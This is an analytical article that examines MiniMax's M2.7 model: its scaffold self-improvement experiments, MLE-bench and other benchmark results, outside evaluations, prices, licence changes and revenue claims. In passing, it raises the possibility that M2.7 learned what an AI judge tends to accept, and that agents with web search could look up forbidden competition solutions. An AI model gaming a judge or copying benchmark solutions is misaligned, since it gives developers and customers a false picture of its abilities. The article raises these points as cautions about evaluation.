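M2.7 also wrote more specific workflow rules for the coding model, such as searching other files for the same mistake after fixing a bug. It added loop detection so that the scaffold could intervene when an agent kept repeating itself, for example by running the same failing command. These are sensible changes that a human engineer might make, but M2.7 found and tested them without supervision.

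The coding model's weights were the same after round 100 as before round 1, and MiniMax does not say that this model was M2.7. A customer who calls M2.7 through the API from a different scaffold would not automatically get the improvement. MiniMax could have changed later weights by training on examples produced with the new scaffold, but it does not report doing so.

The 30% is also hard to interpret without the starting score. If the coding model originally solved 40% of the tasks, a relative gain of 30% would take it to 52%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would take it to 70%. MiniMax does not say how many tasks there were or how often it repeated each test.

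MiniMax also does not say whether it checked the final scaffold on tasks that M2.7 had not used while making its changes. This is the most important omission, because a process that keeps whatever scores best will also keep some lucky results. If a test had 100 tasks and the model had an even chance of solving each one, its score would average 50 and typically vary by about five points between runs. If M2.7 then made 100 changes that had no effect, the best of the 100 scores would still be about 62 or 63 on average, an apparent improvement of 25%.

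Real results should vary less than this, because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Repeating the tests would reduce the variation further. It is also obvious why some changes, such as loop detection, would help. M2.7 probably did improve the scaffold, but part of the 30% gain may be luck or may apply only to those tests.

### The machine-learning competitions

The third experiment is easier to check because it used a public benchmark, MLE Bench Lite. OpenAI built the full benchmark, MLE-bench, from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. The Lite version contains 22 of the less complex competitions. Its tasks include identifying dog breeds in photographs, predicting taxi fares in New York and recognizing whale calls in recordings.

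For each task, the agent receives the data, trains a model and submits predictions for a set of test cases. The benchmark awards a medal if the score would have earned one on the original Kaggle leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The comparison with human results is approximate, because Kaggle keeps its original test answers private and OpenAI had to make new test sets from the public training data.

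MiniMax gave M2.7 a command line, web search and one Nvidia A30 processor per competition, with a limit of 24 hours. After each round, M2.7 wrote a short memory file and criticized its own results, then used these notes to plan the next round. For the final score, MiniMax took the version that had done best on validation data, which is set aside for choosing between versions, and graded it on the separate test set. This procedure is sound because M2.7 could not use the test scores to choose a version.

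MiniMax ran the whole set three times. The best run won medals in 15 of the 22 competitions (68%), with nine gold, five silver and one bronze. The average was 66.6%, which matches 44 medals in 66 attempts. If no run won more than 15, the other two must have won 15 and 14, so the total varied by only one medal between runs.

The technical report gives scores for five other models. The medal counts below are calculated from those percentages, assuming three runs for each model.

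| Model | Developer | Average medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 71.2% | 47 |
| M2.7 | MiniMax | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 66.6% | 44 |
| M2.5 | MiniMax | 51.5% | 34 |

In its launch post, MiniMax ranked M2.7 behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The later report shows that Sonnet 4.6 was also ahead, so M2.7 tied with Gemini for fourth place, not third. MiniMax may have tested Sonnet after the launch or left its score out of the post.

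M2.7 won ten more medals than M2.5, a clear improvement that is much larger than the variation between M2.7's runs. The gap to GPT-5.4 is three medals, or one per run, and could be partly chance. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) warns that published differences on MLE-bench are sometimes smaller than the variation between runs of the same agent.

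MiniMax calls this result the most direct evidence of M2.7's capacity for self-evolution. But M2.7 itself did not change over the 24 hours; it improved the models it was training for the competitions, such as a classifier for dog photographs. The experiment shows that M2.7 can do machine-learning engineering, which a model would need to help develop its successor. Since M2.7's training data included such tasks, ordinary training on similar work may explain much of the improvement.

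M2.7's medal rate rose during each run, and MiniMax presents this as the agent building on its own feedback. However, the best result so far tends to improve with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing from earlier ones. To separate the two effects, MiniMax would need to compare these runs with those of an agent that spends the same 24 hours making independent attempts, and it does not report such a comparison.

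Brilliantov and his co-authors made that comparison on a larger set of MLE-bench tasks, mainly with GLM 5.2, another Chinese model. They tested one method that started each attempt from scratch and three that built on earlier attempts. The largest difference between any two methods was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so the true difference could easily be zero. Letting the model read files and run commands directly made a much bigger difference. M2.7 also had that access, which may have contributed more to its score than the memory files and self-criticism did. The study's results also suggest that weaker models benefit more from a carefully designed scaffold, so the findings may not fully apply to M2.7.

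MiniMax's two accounts also differ on who built the scaffold for this test. In March the company wrote, "We designed and implemented a simple harness" (another word for scaffold). In its May report it said the scaffold contained no human-written code. Both can be true if staff decided how the scaffold should work and had a model write the code. In that case, people still designed the cycle of memory and self-criticism that M2.7 worked within.

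Web search raises a different problem. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) explain that the benchmark's rules forbid agents from looking at solutions online, and that many are available on Kaggle and GitHub. They provide one tool that searches an agent's logs for broken rules and another that compares its code with popular Kaggle solutions. MiniMax does not mention using either tool or blocking those websites. This makes the 66.6% less certain, though it is not evidence that M2.7 copied anything.

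Several of the tasks also have flaws. The developers say on the *MLE-Bench* code page that one of the 22, about requests for free pizza, contains a data field that gives away the answer and should be dropped. In three others, the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny change in accuracy can decide a medal. These problems affect every model in MiniMax's comparison, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

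The same page lists agents that had scored higher before M2.7's release. MLEvolve, a scaffold running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 80.3% of attempts at the Lite tasks in February 2026, with a 12-hour limit. ML-Master 2.0 had reached 75.8% in December 2025 with a DeepSeek model. The scores are a poor way to compare the models because the hardware and scaffolds differed, but the scores do show that M2.7's result was not a record for the benchmark.

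When MiniMax released M2.7's successor, M3, it used a test closer to its own work. In PostTrainBench, an agent has 12 hours to create training data for four language models that have had only basic training, train them and check the results. The agent changes the weights of these models but not its own. MiniMax reported that M3 scored 0.37, compared with 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.39 for GPT-5.5. Its announcement did not include a score for M2.7.

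## How M2.7 performs in tests

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares M2.7 with other models on 23 benchmarks, including MLE Bench Lite. The other models are again Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading proprietary models of March 2026. By the time MiniMax published the report in May, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows eight of the benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and all are percentages except those for GDPval-AA, which are converted ratings.

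| Test and what it asks for | M2.7 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: repair real software projects | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: complete tasks at a command line | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| BrowseComp: find obscure facts on the web | 77.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
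| GDPval-AA: produce professional office work | 50.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| Finance Modeling Pro: build financial models in Excel | 57.0 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 35.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 89.8 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: answer very hard expert questions | 28.0 | 19.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro: answer questions across many subjects | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

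### Strengths and weaknesses at release

M2.7 was close to the leaders at repairing software. It scored 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro, 1.5 points behind GPT-5.4. But all six models were within 3.5 points of each other, and M2.5 was nearly as close to the top, so this result does little to explain why customers might have switched to M2.7. On Multi-SWE-bench, another repair test, M2.7 scored 52.7, the best of the models MiniMax compared and its only outright first place in the 23 tests.

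M2.7 did much worse on command-line work, scoring 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, behind all four rivals and 18 points behind GPT-5.4. These tasks involve operating and debugging a whole system, while a repair task starts from a described problem in an existing project. A customer who wanted a model to run servers would have had more reason to pay for GPT-5.4 than one who wanted a model to fix bugs.

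M2.7 also trailed on broad knowledge. It beat Opus 4.6 by a fraction of a point on GPQA-Diamond, but scored below all four rivals on Humanity's Last Exam and had the lowest MMLU-Pro score in the table.

M2.7's MMLU-Pro score was 3.4 points below M2.5's, the only decline among the 23 tests. MiniMax does not comment on it. The company says that every test in a chart of eleven improved from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7, but that chart cannot include MMLU-Pro. M2.5 scored 85.2 on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the MMLU-Pro figure is right, M2.7 lost some general knowledge, or some ability to use it, while improving at most other things.

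M2.7 improved most in office work. It gained 23.2 points over M2.5 on Finance Modeling Pro, 15.0 on GDPval-AA and 13.5 on MEWC v2, a set of 100 hard spreadsheet problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship. By contrast, it gained 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro and 1.5 on BrowseComp. MiniMax had made most of its progress on BrowseComp earlier, going from 44.0 with the original M2 to 76.3 with M2.5.

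MiniMax says M2.7 achieved these results with about a tenth of the active parameters of its rivals. M2.7's count of about 10 billion is well documented, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can check the comparison.

### Who wrote the tests and who ran them

MiniMax wrote seven of the 23 tests itself. Besides Finance Modeling Pro and MEWC v2, they are:

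- NL2Repo, in which a model builds a software project from a written description
- VIBE-Pro, in which it builds complete applications
- HyperTask, which sets about 100 requirements for each long programming task
- RISE, which requires research on real websites through a browser
- MM Claw, which uses common tasks from OpenClaw, a popular personal agent

A company's private tests have one advantage over public ones, which is that other developers cannot train their models on the questions. But nobody outside MiniMax can rerun its private tests, and its staff prepare training data knowing what those tests measure.

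M2.7 gained an average of 11.2 points over M2.5 on MiniMax's seven tests and 5.4 points on the other 16. MiniMax naturally wrote tests for the kinds of work it had added training data for, so the larger gain does not necessarily mean that its tests were biased. M2.7 also came first on none of the seven, which is some evidence that MiniMax did not choose tasks to make its model look better than its rivals. On MM Claw, for example, it scored 62.7, slightly behind Sonnet 4.6 at 64.2 and far behind Opus 4.6 at 75.4.

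M2.7's VIBE-Pro result warrants more caution. M2.7 and Opus 4.6 both scored 55.6, and MiniMax concluded in its launch post that customers could hand web, Android, iOS and simulation tasks directly to M2.7. A score of 55.6 hardly supports that, since it means a lot of the work was incomplete or wrong. An AI agent also judges the test, much as in M2.7's training, so M2.7 may have learned what such a judge tends to accept, which would help less with human users.

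Fifteen of the remaining tests are public benchmarks that MiniMax ran itself or scored under another organization's rules. They include SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and BrowseComp. Other researchers can use the same questions, though small differences in the set-up may give them different scores. The last test, GDPval-AA, is a version of an OpenAI office-work benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, runs and scores it.

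MiniMax also said that M2.7 had helped its engineers restore live systems in under three minutes "on multiple occasions", and that finance practitioners found its work usable as a first draft. MiniMax does not say how many attempts failed, so these anecdotes are weak evidence of how often a customer could expect the same result.

### How the set-up changes a score

A benchmark measures a model together with its scaffold. MiniMax ran SWE-bench Pro and three similar tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after replacing the agent's standard instructions, but it ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. If one scaffold finds relevant files more reliably, its model scores higher without being better at programming. The comparison between M2.7 and M2.5 is fairer because both ran in Claude Code.

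For Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax ran its own models in a scaffold called Terminus-2 but took some rivals' scores from their developers' reports, without marking which ones. Developers have good reason to choose a scaffold that suits their model, so part of M2.7's 18-point deficit to GPT-5.4 could come from the software around the model. I would not expect that to explain the whole gap, given its size.

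Scores also vary by chance, so MiniMax averaged four runs on these tests, which halves the random variation in the scores. MiniMax does not publish how much single runs vary, but if they typically varied by two points, the averages would vary by one point, and the difference between two models' averages by about 1.4. Chance could then easily explain M2.7's gain of 0.8 points over M2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but not its gain of 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

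Time limits favour fast models. Each task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a two-hour limit. At 88 tokens a second, the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for M2.7 in the summer, a model can write at most about 630,000 tokens in that time. Waiting for programs to compile or tests to finish reduces this number. An agent gets no credit for a task it would have finished ten minutes after the limit.

In the web research tests, MiniMax's scaffold deleted the model's earlier replies and search results whenever the text reached 30% of the maximum length, which for M2.7 would be around 60,000 tokens. This lets a long search continue, but the model may have to find the same information again. A different rule for what to keep could change the BrowseComp scores, and perhaps the models' ranking.

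MiniMax says it tested each rival at its strongest reasoning setting, and lists "high" for GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis tested the same model at "xhigh", so MiniMax's results may understate what GPT-5.4 could do.

### Artificial Analysis's evaluation

One week after the launch, Artificial Analysis published its own results in *MiniMax M2.7: Everything you need to know* (2026). It scored M2.7 at 50 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of agent work, coding, knowledge and reasoning. M2.5 had scored 42. M2.7 tied with GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and was ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at 49 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 47.

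Outside evaluation broadly confirms MiniMax's figures. Artificial Analysis later listed M2.7 at 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, 76% on a test of following instructions and 47% on scientific programming, all matching MiniMax's table. Its scores were about three points lower than MiniMax's on GPQA-Diamond (87% against 89.8%) and on a test of reasoning over long texts (69% against 72.0%). These modest differences make M2.7's improvement on the two tests look larger in MiniMax's table than in the outside evaluation.

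Artificial Analysis also found that M2.7 scored 11 percentage points lower than M2.5 on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests. MiniMax had used this benchmark when it chose the attention design for M2, but left it out of its comparison table for M2.7. M2.7 might have been worse than M2.5 for a business that wanted to automate its help desk.

The office-work result needs some interpretation. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis compares models' work on the same tasks and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. M2.7's rating was 1494. The 50.0 in MiniMax's table comes from a conversion:

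**score = (Elo rating − 500) ÷ 2,000**

This gives 49.7% for M2.7, which rounds to 50. It does not mean that M2.7 completed half of the tasks. The ratings themselves are more informative, because they predict how often one model's work should be preferred to another's:

**expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))**

M2.7 should win about 84% of comparisons against M2.5, which is rated 1203, and about 27% against GPT-5.4, which is rated 1667. The gain over M2.5 is therefore very large, and the eight-point gap between M2.7 and GPT-5.4 in MiniMax's table reflects a clear difference in quality.

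Some of that gain may come from training on the test's tasks. In its technical report, MiniMax says it built its office-work training data around GDPval, starting with a usable subset of the benchmark's tasks and adding many more of its own. GDPval-AA uses the tasks OpenAI made public. MiniMax does not mention keeping any of them out of training, or say whether M2.5 had used the same data. Independent scoring cannot correct for this, and the office-work result was one of the main reasons for M2.7's higher index score. M2.7 probably did improve at office work, since it also improved greatly on the spreadsheet tests, but 84% may overstate its advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

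The other main reason was that M2.7 made up fewer answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, M2.7 scored +1 and M2.5 scored −40. Of the questions M2.7 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 34%, down from 89% for M2.5. This share, called the hallucination rate, was 46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

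These figures allow a rough reconstruction of what changed, ignoring partly correct answers:

| Out of 100 questions | M2.5 | M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 26 |
| Wrong | 66 | 25 |
| Declined | 8 | 49 |

M2.7 showed about the same knowledge as M2.5 but declined to answer much more often. This helps customers who would otherwise have to catch false answers. It is also consistent with M2.7's weak results on broad knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that M2.5 had hallucinated more than M2.1, so part of the improvement reversed an earlier setback.

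M2.7 used about 87 million output tokens to complete the index, 55% more than M2.5's 56 million. GLM-5, which got the same score as M2.7, used 110 million. The price per token had not changed from M2.5 to M2.7, but running the whole index cost $176 with M2.7, 41% more than the $125 it cost with M2.5. GLM-5 cost $547. M2.7 was therefore cheap for its quality, but a customer who moved the same work from M2.5 could pay more, which would raise MiniMax's revenue without any new customers.

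### M2.7's standing in late 2026

M2.7 shared the top score among the Chinese models in that comparison for only about five weeks. By the end of April, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro had scored 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The leading proprietary model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. For roughly the second half of the two months in which MiniMax's ARR doubled, customers could choose from at least three newer open-weight models that scored higher than M2.7.

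MiniMax released M3 at the start of June. It scored 55, five points above M2.7, and did better on most of the individual tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (37% compared with M2.7's 28%). It did slightly worse on scientific programming.

Later index scores look much lower because Artificial Analysis has repeatedly made the index harder. In June, it replaced three tests with more difficult versions, removed another and gave agent work more weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models had little room left to improve, and added more private test sets to make the index harder to game. In the following table, only scores in the same row are comparable.

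| Index version | M2.5 | M2.7 | M3 | M3.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, until mid-June 2026 | 42 | 50 | 55 | – |
| 4.1, summer 2026 | 34 (estimate) | 38 | 44 | – |
| 5.0.1, autumn 2026 | – | – | 19 | 29 |

M2.7's score fell from 50 to 38 because the tests got harder; the model's weights stayed the same. Artificial Analysis does not list a score for M2.7 on the current version of the tests. M3 scored five or six points higher than M2.7 on both earlier versions, so M2.7 would probably score below M3's current 19.

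That would put M2.7 far behind the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* with a score of 65, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 and MiniMax's M3.1-Flash has 29. In an October version of the leaderboard, M3 was already around 65th of 83 entries, though many of these were the same model at different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis now marks M2.7 as deprecated and suggests M3 instead, though it rates M3 below average among open-weight models of similar size.

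## Access, prices and licence

When M2.7 launched on 18 March, users had to send their text to MiniMax. They could pay by the token through the API, take out a subscription or use the MiniMax Agent app. VentureBeat reported that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to the companies running a model, also offered M2.7 from the first day. But a week later Artificial Analysis still listed MiniMax's API as the only one serving the model, so OpenRouter's requests presumably went to MiniMax too. After MiniMax published the weights on 11 April, people could also run the model on their own machines or another company's.

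| Route | Who runs the model | What MiniMax earns |
|---|---|---|
| API | MiniMax | A charge for every token |
| Coding Plan, later Token Plan | MiniMax | A fixed monthly or yearly fee |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax | Whatever users pay for the app |
| Another company's cloud | That company | Any fee the two companies have agreed |
| Downloaded weights | The customer | Nothing for personal use; any agreed fee for commercial use |

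### What a task costs

MiniMax charges most for the text a model writes and least for text that it has already processed and can reread from a cache. MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* gives these prices per million tokens:

| | M2.7 | M2.7-highspeed | M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.30 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Output | $1.20 | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| Writing to the cache | $0.375 | $0.375 | $0.375 |

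MiniMax charged the same for ordinary input and output on M2.7 as on M2.5, but it doubled the price of reading from the cache. Artificial Analysis reported that the two models cost the same per token, which is not true of cache reads. Price Per Token's *MiniMax M2.7 API Pricing 2026* (2026) shows the higher rate on 21 March, three days after the launch. The increase mainly affects agents, which rely heavily on the cache.

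Without caching, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 while repairing a program would cost $0.66 to run on M2.7 (2 × $0.30 for input plus 0.05 × $1.20 for output). Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model that Anthropic released the same spring, cost $5 per million input tokens, according to *MiniMax drops M3*, a short post on Telegram. The input alone would cost $10 on Opus, about 15 times M2.7's total. Opus might need fewer tokens or fewer attempts, but it would have to use far fewer tokens overall to match M2.7's cost.

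If 1.8 million of the two million tokens are repeats that M2.7 reads from the cache, and MiniMax stores the other 200,000 there for later steps, the repeats cost $0.108, the new text $0.075 and the output $0.06, or about 24 cents in total. The same token counts on M2.5 cost about 19 cents. A customer who ran agents thus paid nearly 30% more for the same traffic, even though the two headline prices had not changed.

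Some reports exaggerated M2.7's price advantage. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) put the model's input price at roughly one fiftieth of Opus 4.6's, which implies that Opus cost $15 per million tokens. M2.7's input price is about one seventeenth of Opus 4.7's, which is $5. The gap to smaller closed models was narrower still. Artificial Analysis spent $278 running its index on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and only 37% less running it on M2.7.

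MiniMax later halved the price of M3, which made it equal to M2.7's for requests of up to 512,000 input tokens, so API customers no longer saved money by staying with M2.7. By November MiniMax was retiring M2.7, according to Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026).

### Subscriptions

In early March, before M2.7, MiniMax sold its Coding Plan for $10, $20 or $50 a month. Subscribers could send 100, 300 or 1,000 prompts every five hours. By the time M2.7 launched, the subscription was called the Token Plan and also covered speech, images, video and music. The prices were the same, but the limits were now 1,500, 4,500 and 15,000 requests. One request was roughly equal to one call to M2.7.

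Each new limit is 15 times the old one. An agent may call the model many times to answer a single prompt, so MiniMax probably changed the unit and left the allowance for text about the same. From 23 March it also capped weekly use at ten times the five-hour limit, at least in its Chinese plans, according to BestHub's *MiniMax M2.7 Review*. Someone who used the full allowance around the clock would reach that cap in about two days.

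Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so heavy use can be very cheap per token. When M3 arrived, MiniMax introduced a $120 plan with about 12.5 billion tokens a month, according to its *Token Plan Migration Guide*. That is just under one cent per million tokens. The same number of tokens would cost $750 through the API, even if they were all cached input, the cheapest kind. MiniMax must expect most subscribers to use much less than their limit.

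The plans are meant for individuals working interactively, and MiniMax recommends paying by the token for software in production. A company that builds M2.7 into a product therefore pays MiniMax more as its customers use the product more, while a programmer on a $20 plan pays a fixed monthly price. MiniMax closed the $10 plan to new customers when it introduced the M3 plans, which doubled the lowest monthly price to the $20 listed in MiniMax's *Token Plan*.

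### Other hosts and private servers

Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.7 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers six companies that sell M2.7 by the token, including MiniMax. Five each charge an average of $0.22 per million tokens for a typical mix of cached input, new input and output. SambaNova charges $0.78 but is by far the fastest, at 400 tokens a second. MiniMax has little advantage over the others apart from its name, since it generates 54 tokens a second, while Fireworks generates 212 and Together AI 93 at the same average price.

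Running the model privately takes expensive hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, MiniMax published M2.7 mostly in a format that uses one byte per weight, so the weights need about 230 gigabytes of memory instead of 460. NVIDIA tested the model on four of its H100 processors, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total.

The remaining 90 gigabytes have to hold, among other things, the data that the attention steps store about earlier tokens. For each token, M2.7 stores two lists of 128 numbers in each of eight sets, in all 62 layers:

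**2 × 128 × 8 × 62 = 126,976 numbers per token**

At two bytes per number, M2.7 stores about a quarter of a megabyte for each token. A text of the maximum length, 204,800 tokens, needs 52 gigabytes of memory. Four H100s could hold only one such text at a time, or a few dozen short ones. A team with several busy agents would need more processors or have to compress the stored data.

Whether private hosting saves money depends mostly on how busy the processors are. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost at full load for requests that read about 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. On NVIDIA's H200, it is $0.10 per million tokens when each user receives 34 tokens a second and $0.20 at 78 tokens a second. MiniMax's API charges $0.40 per million for the same mix without caching. The break-even point is:

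**share of time the processors must be busy = cost per token at full load ÷ API price per token**

This means an H200 would have to be busy 25% to 50% of the time. SemiAnalysis estimates a cost of $0.04 to $0.10 on the newer B200, which lowers the range to 10% to 25%. These estimates assume the costs of a large cloud company that owns its hardware, at $1.22 an hour for an H200. A customer who rented H200s at twice that rate would have to keep them busy 50% to 100% of the time.

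Few small teams could do that. If a team's agents process ten million tokens a day, the API costs about $4 a day at this mix. Four H200s would cost $117 a day even at the owner's rate, not counting maintenance labor. Private hosting makes financial sense for large, steady workloads, and some organizations may choose it even when it costs more because their data must stay on site. A business that hosts the model for either reason also needs MiniMax's permission.

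### From closed weights to a restrictive licence

MiniMax released the weights of M2.5 within about a day of announcing the model. It took 24 days to release those of M2.7, and a week after the launch it had still not said whether it would. Ryan Lee, who handles developer relations at MiniMax, later wrote on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that there had been "real internal disagreement" about releasing the weights. He said that he had pushed for the release and that the licence was the best outcome he could get.

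MiniMax seems to have changed the licence terms shortly before M2.7's public release. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* preserves an earlier licence for the code in the model's repository. This was the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software, with an added requirement that commercial products display the name "MiniMax M2.7". Developers on Hugging Face also found a milder licence that had been in the repository six hours before the release.

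The licence MiniMax adopted is much stricter. *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (ScanCode LicenseDB, 2026) forbids commercial use without prior written authorization, and those who get permission must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". It defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", such as selling a service that relies on the model or deploying a modified version for a commercial purpose. The licence forbids military use altogether.

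MiniMax titled this licence "Non-Commercial License" but labelled the release "modified MIT" on Hugging Face. NVIDIA has used both names on its pages for MiniMax M2.7. One page gives the licence as "Modified MIT" and describes the model as ready for commercial use. Another, dated 12 April, names the non-commercial licence and limits the model to research and development. Only the second description fits the licence's terms. Lee agreed that "modified MIT" had been a poor choice and said he had changed it.

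Developers also asked whether they could use their own copy of M2.7 to write a commercial program. Lee said this was "absolutely allowed and free", according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, and MiniMax added a fifth clause to the licence. The clause permits free personal use, including coding and building applications on one's own hardware, as well as non-commercial research and teaching.

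The new clause probably protects a freelance programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write a client's website. It less clearly protects a company that sets up a server for 50 programmers, since that is hardly personal use. One developer had argued that if a volunteer used M2.7 to fix Linux, the fix would break the licence as soon as a business ran the repaired version. That reading seems too broad, because the terms cover the software and works derived from it and do not mention the code that the model writes.

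Businesses had far more freedom with M2.5. Artificial Analysis simplified when it described the model as available under the MIT licence, but the terms in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* (2026) allow commercial use without payment or permission, so a cloud company could sell access to the model without paying MiniMax. Anyone who redistributes the model has to include the licence and a copyright notice, and military use is again forbidden.

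### Why MiniMax restricted commercial use

In February, Price Per Token listed 13 providers of M2.5. The cheapest, DeepInfra, charged $0.27 for input and $0.95 for output, below MiniMax's own prices. While M2.7's weights were still closed, CIW argued that giving away leading models undercuts the API business that shareholders expect to grow. Old Zhang's AI Learning took a similar view of the licence, pointing to cheap coding subscriptions that Chinese cloud companies had built on open models.

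Lee gave "business sustainability" as one reason for the new terms. In a statement that another developer quoted on Hugging Face, he also complained that some hosts ran MiniMax's models badly, for instance by compressing them too much, and that users then blamed MiniMax. The developer replied that MiniMax could solve this by controlling the use of its name, without restricting the model. The objection is fair, but a trademark would not stop a competent host from charging less than MiniMax.

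The licence seems to have given MiniMax some control over rival hosts. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that Ollama, a company that helps people run open models, obtained a commercial licence before offering M2.7 in its cloud. AWS's *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock* lists M2, M2.1 and M2.5 but not M2.7, though Amazon does not give the licence as the reason. None of the hosts that Artificial Analysis tracks undercuts MiniMax's average price, but OpenRouter has offered M2.7 at 30% off, or $0.21 for input and $0.84 for output.

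Many developers thought MiniMax was giving up the openness that had attracted them to its models. On the Hugging Face page for MiniMax M2.7, one called the model "proprietary code with viewable weights". Another predicted that the licence would hurt adoption, as he believed Gemma 3's licence had before Google chose more permissive terms for Gemma 4. Others replied that people should not complain about a free model that had cost millions to develop. The most important objection for MiniMax's business came from a user who liked the model but was considering alternatives because he could not tell whether the licence allowed his use.

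The restriction did not stop people from downloading M2.7. MiniMax's Hugging Face page shows about 909,000 downloads in a month, although automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of users is lower. The restriction may have deterred businesses more than hobbyists, and MiniMax loosened the terms with its next model. According to *MiniMax drops M3*, companies can use M3 commercially for free until their product earns $20 million a year, provided they send MiniMax an email. Those terms exempt small developers from fees but still let MiniMax charge large hosts, which suggests that the hosts were its main concern all along.

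## Checking the revenue claims against the accounts

MiniMax published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) on 26 August 2026, three months after it announced that its ARR had doubled. The document reports first-half revenue of $116.6 million, compared with $30.4 million a year earlier. It gives no ARR, but it can still be used to check the spring figures, because a company with an ARR of $300 million should be recording about $25 million of revenue a month.

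### How the choice of period changes ARR

The formula for ARR is simple:

**ARR = revenue in the period × 365 ÷ days in the period**

No accounting standard defines annual recurring revenue (ARR). PrimeCalcPro's *如何计算Annual Recurring Revenue* explains the textbook version, which covers only subscriptions. A company with $5,000 of monthly subscription revenue multiplies it by 12 to get an ARR of $60,000, leaving out one-time sales. AI companies and analysts often include pay-per-use income as well. Longport reported that Goldman Sachs put MiniMax's ARR from the OpenRouter marketplace alone at about $40 million, based on average token use over four weeks.

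The length of the period hardly matters for a stable business, but it matters a lot for one that is growing fast. Suppose a company's daily revenue doubles every 60 days and reaches $1 million on 31 May. It could then report any of these figures:

| Period ending 31 May | Average revenue per day | ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Last day | $1.00 million | $365 million |
| Last 7 days | $0.96 million | $351 million |
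| Last 30 days | $0.85 million | $308 million |
| Last 90 days | $0.62 million | $227 million |

All four are arithmetically correct. A shorter period gives a better idea of the current level, but an unusual day can distort it. If 1,000 customers buy a $500 yearly plan during a one-day promotion, the company takes in $500,000. Annualizing that day's payments would add $182.5 million to ARR, and annualizing that week's would add $26 million, although these customers pay only $500,000 a year in total. A company can avoid this distortion by counting revenue as it earns it instead of when customers pay.

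The length of the month also affects ARR. A company that earned $12.5 million in February and multiplied it by 12 would report an ARR of $150 million. The formula above gives $163 million because it accounts for February having only 28 days.

These choices have little effect on a company's reported growth if it uses the same period every time, but changing the period between two announcements can exaggerate that growth. In the example, the company's ARR at the end of March would have been $154 million, based on the previous 30 days. If it compared that with the seven-day figure for late May, it would report growth of 127%, although its revenue had grown by 100%.

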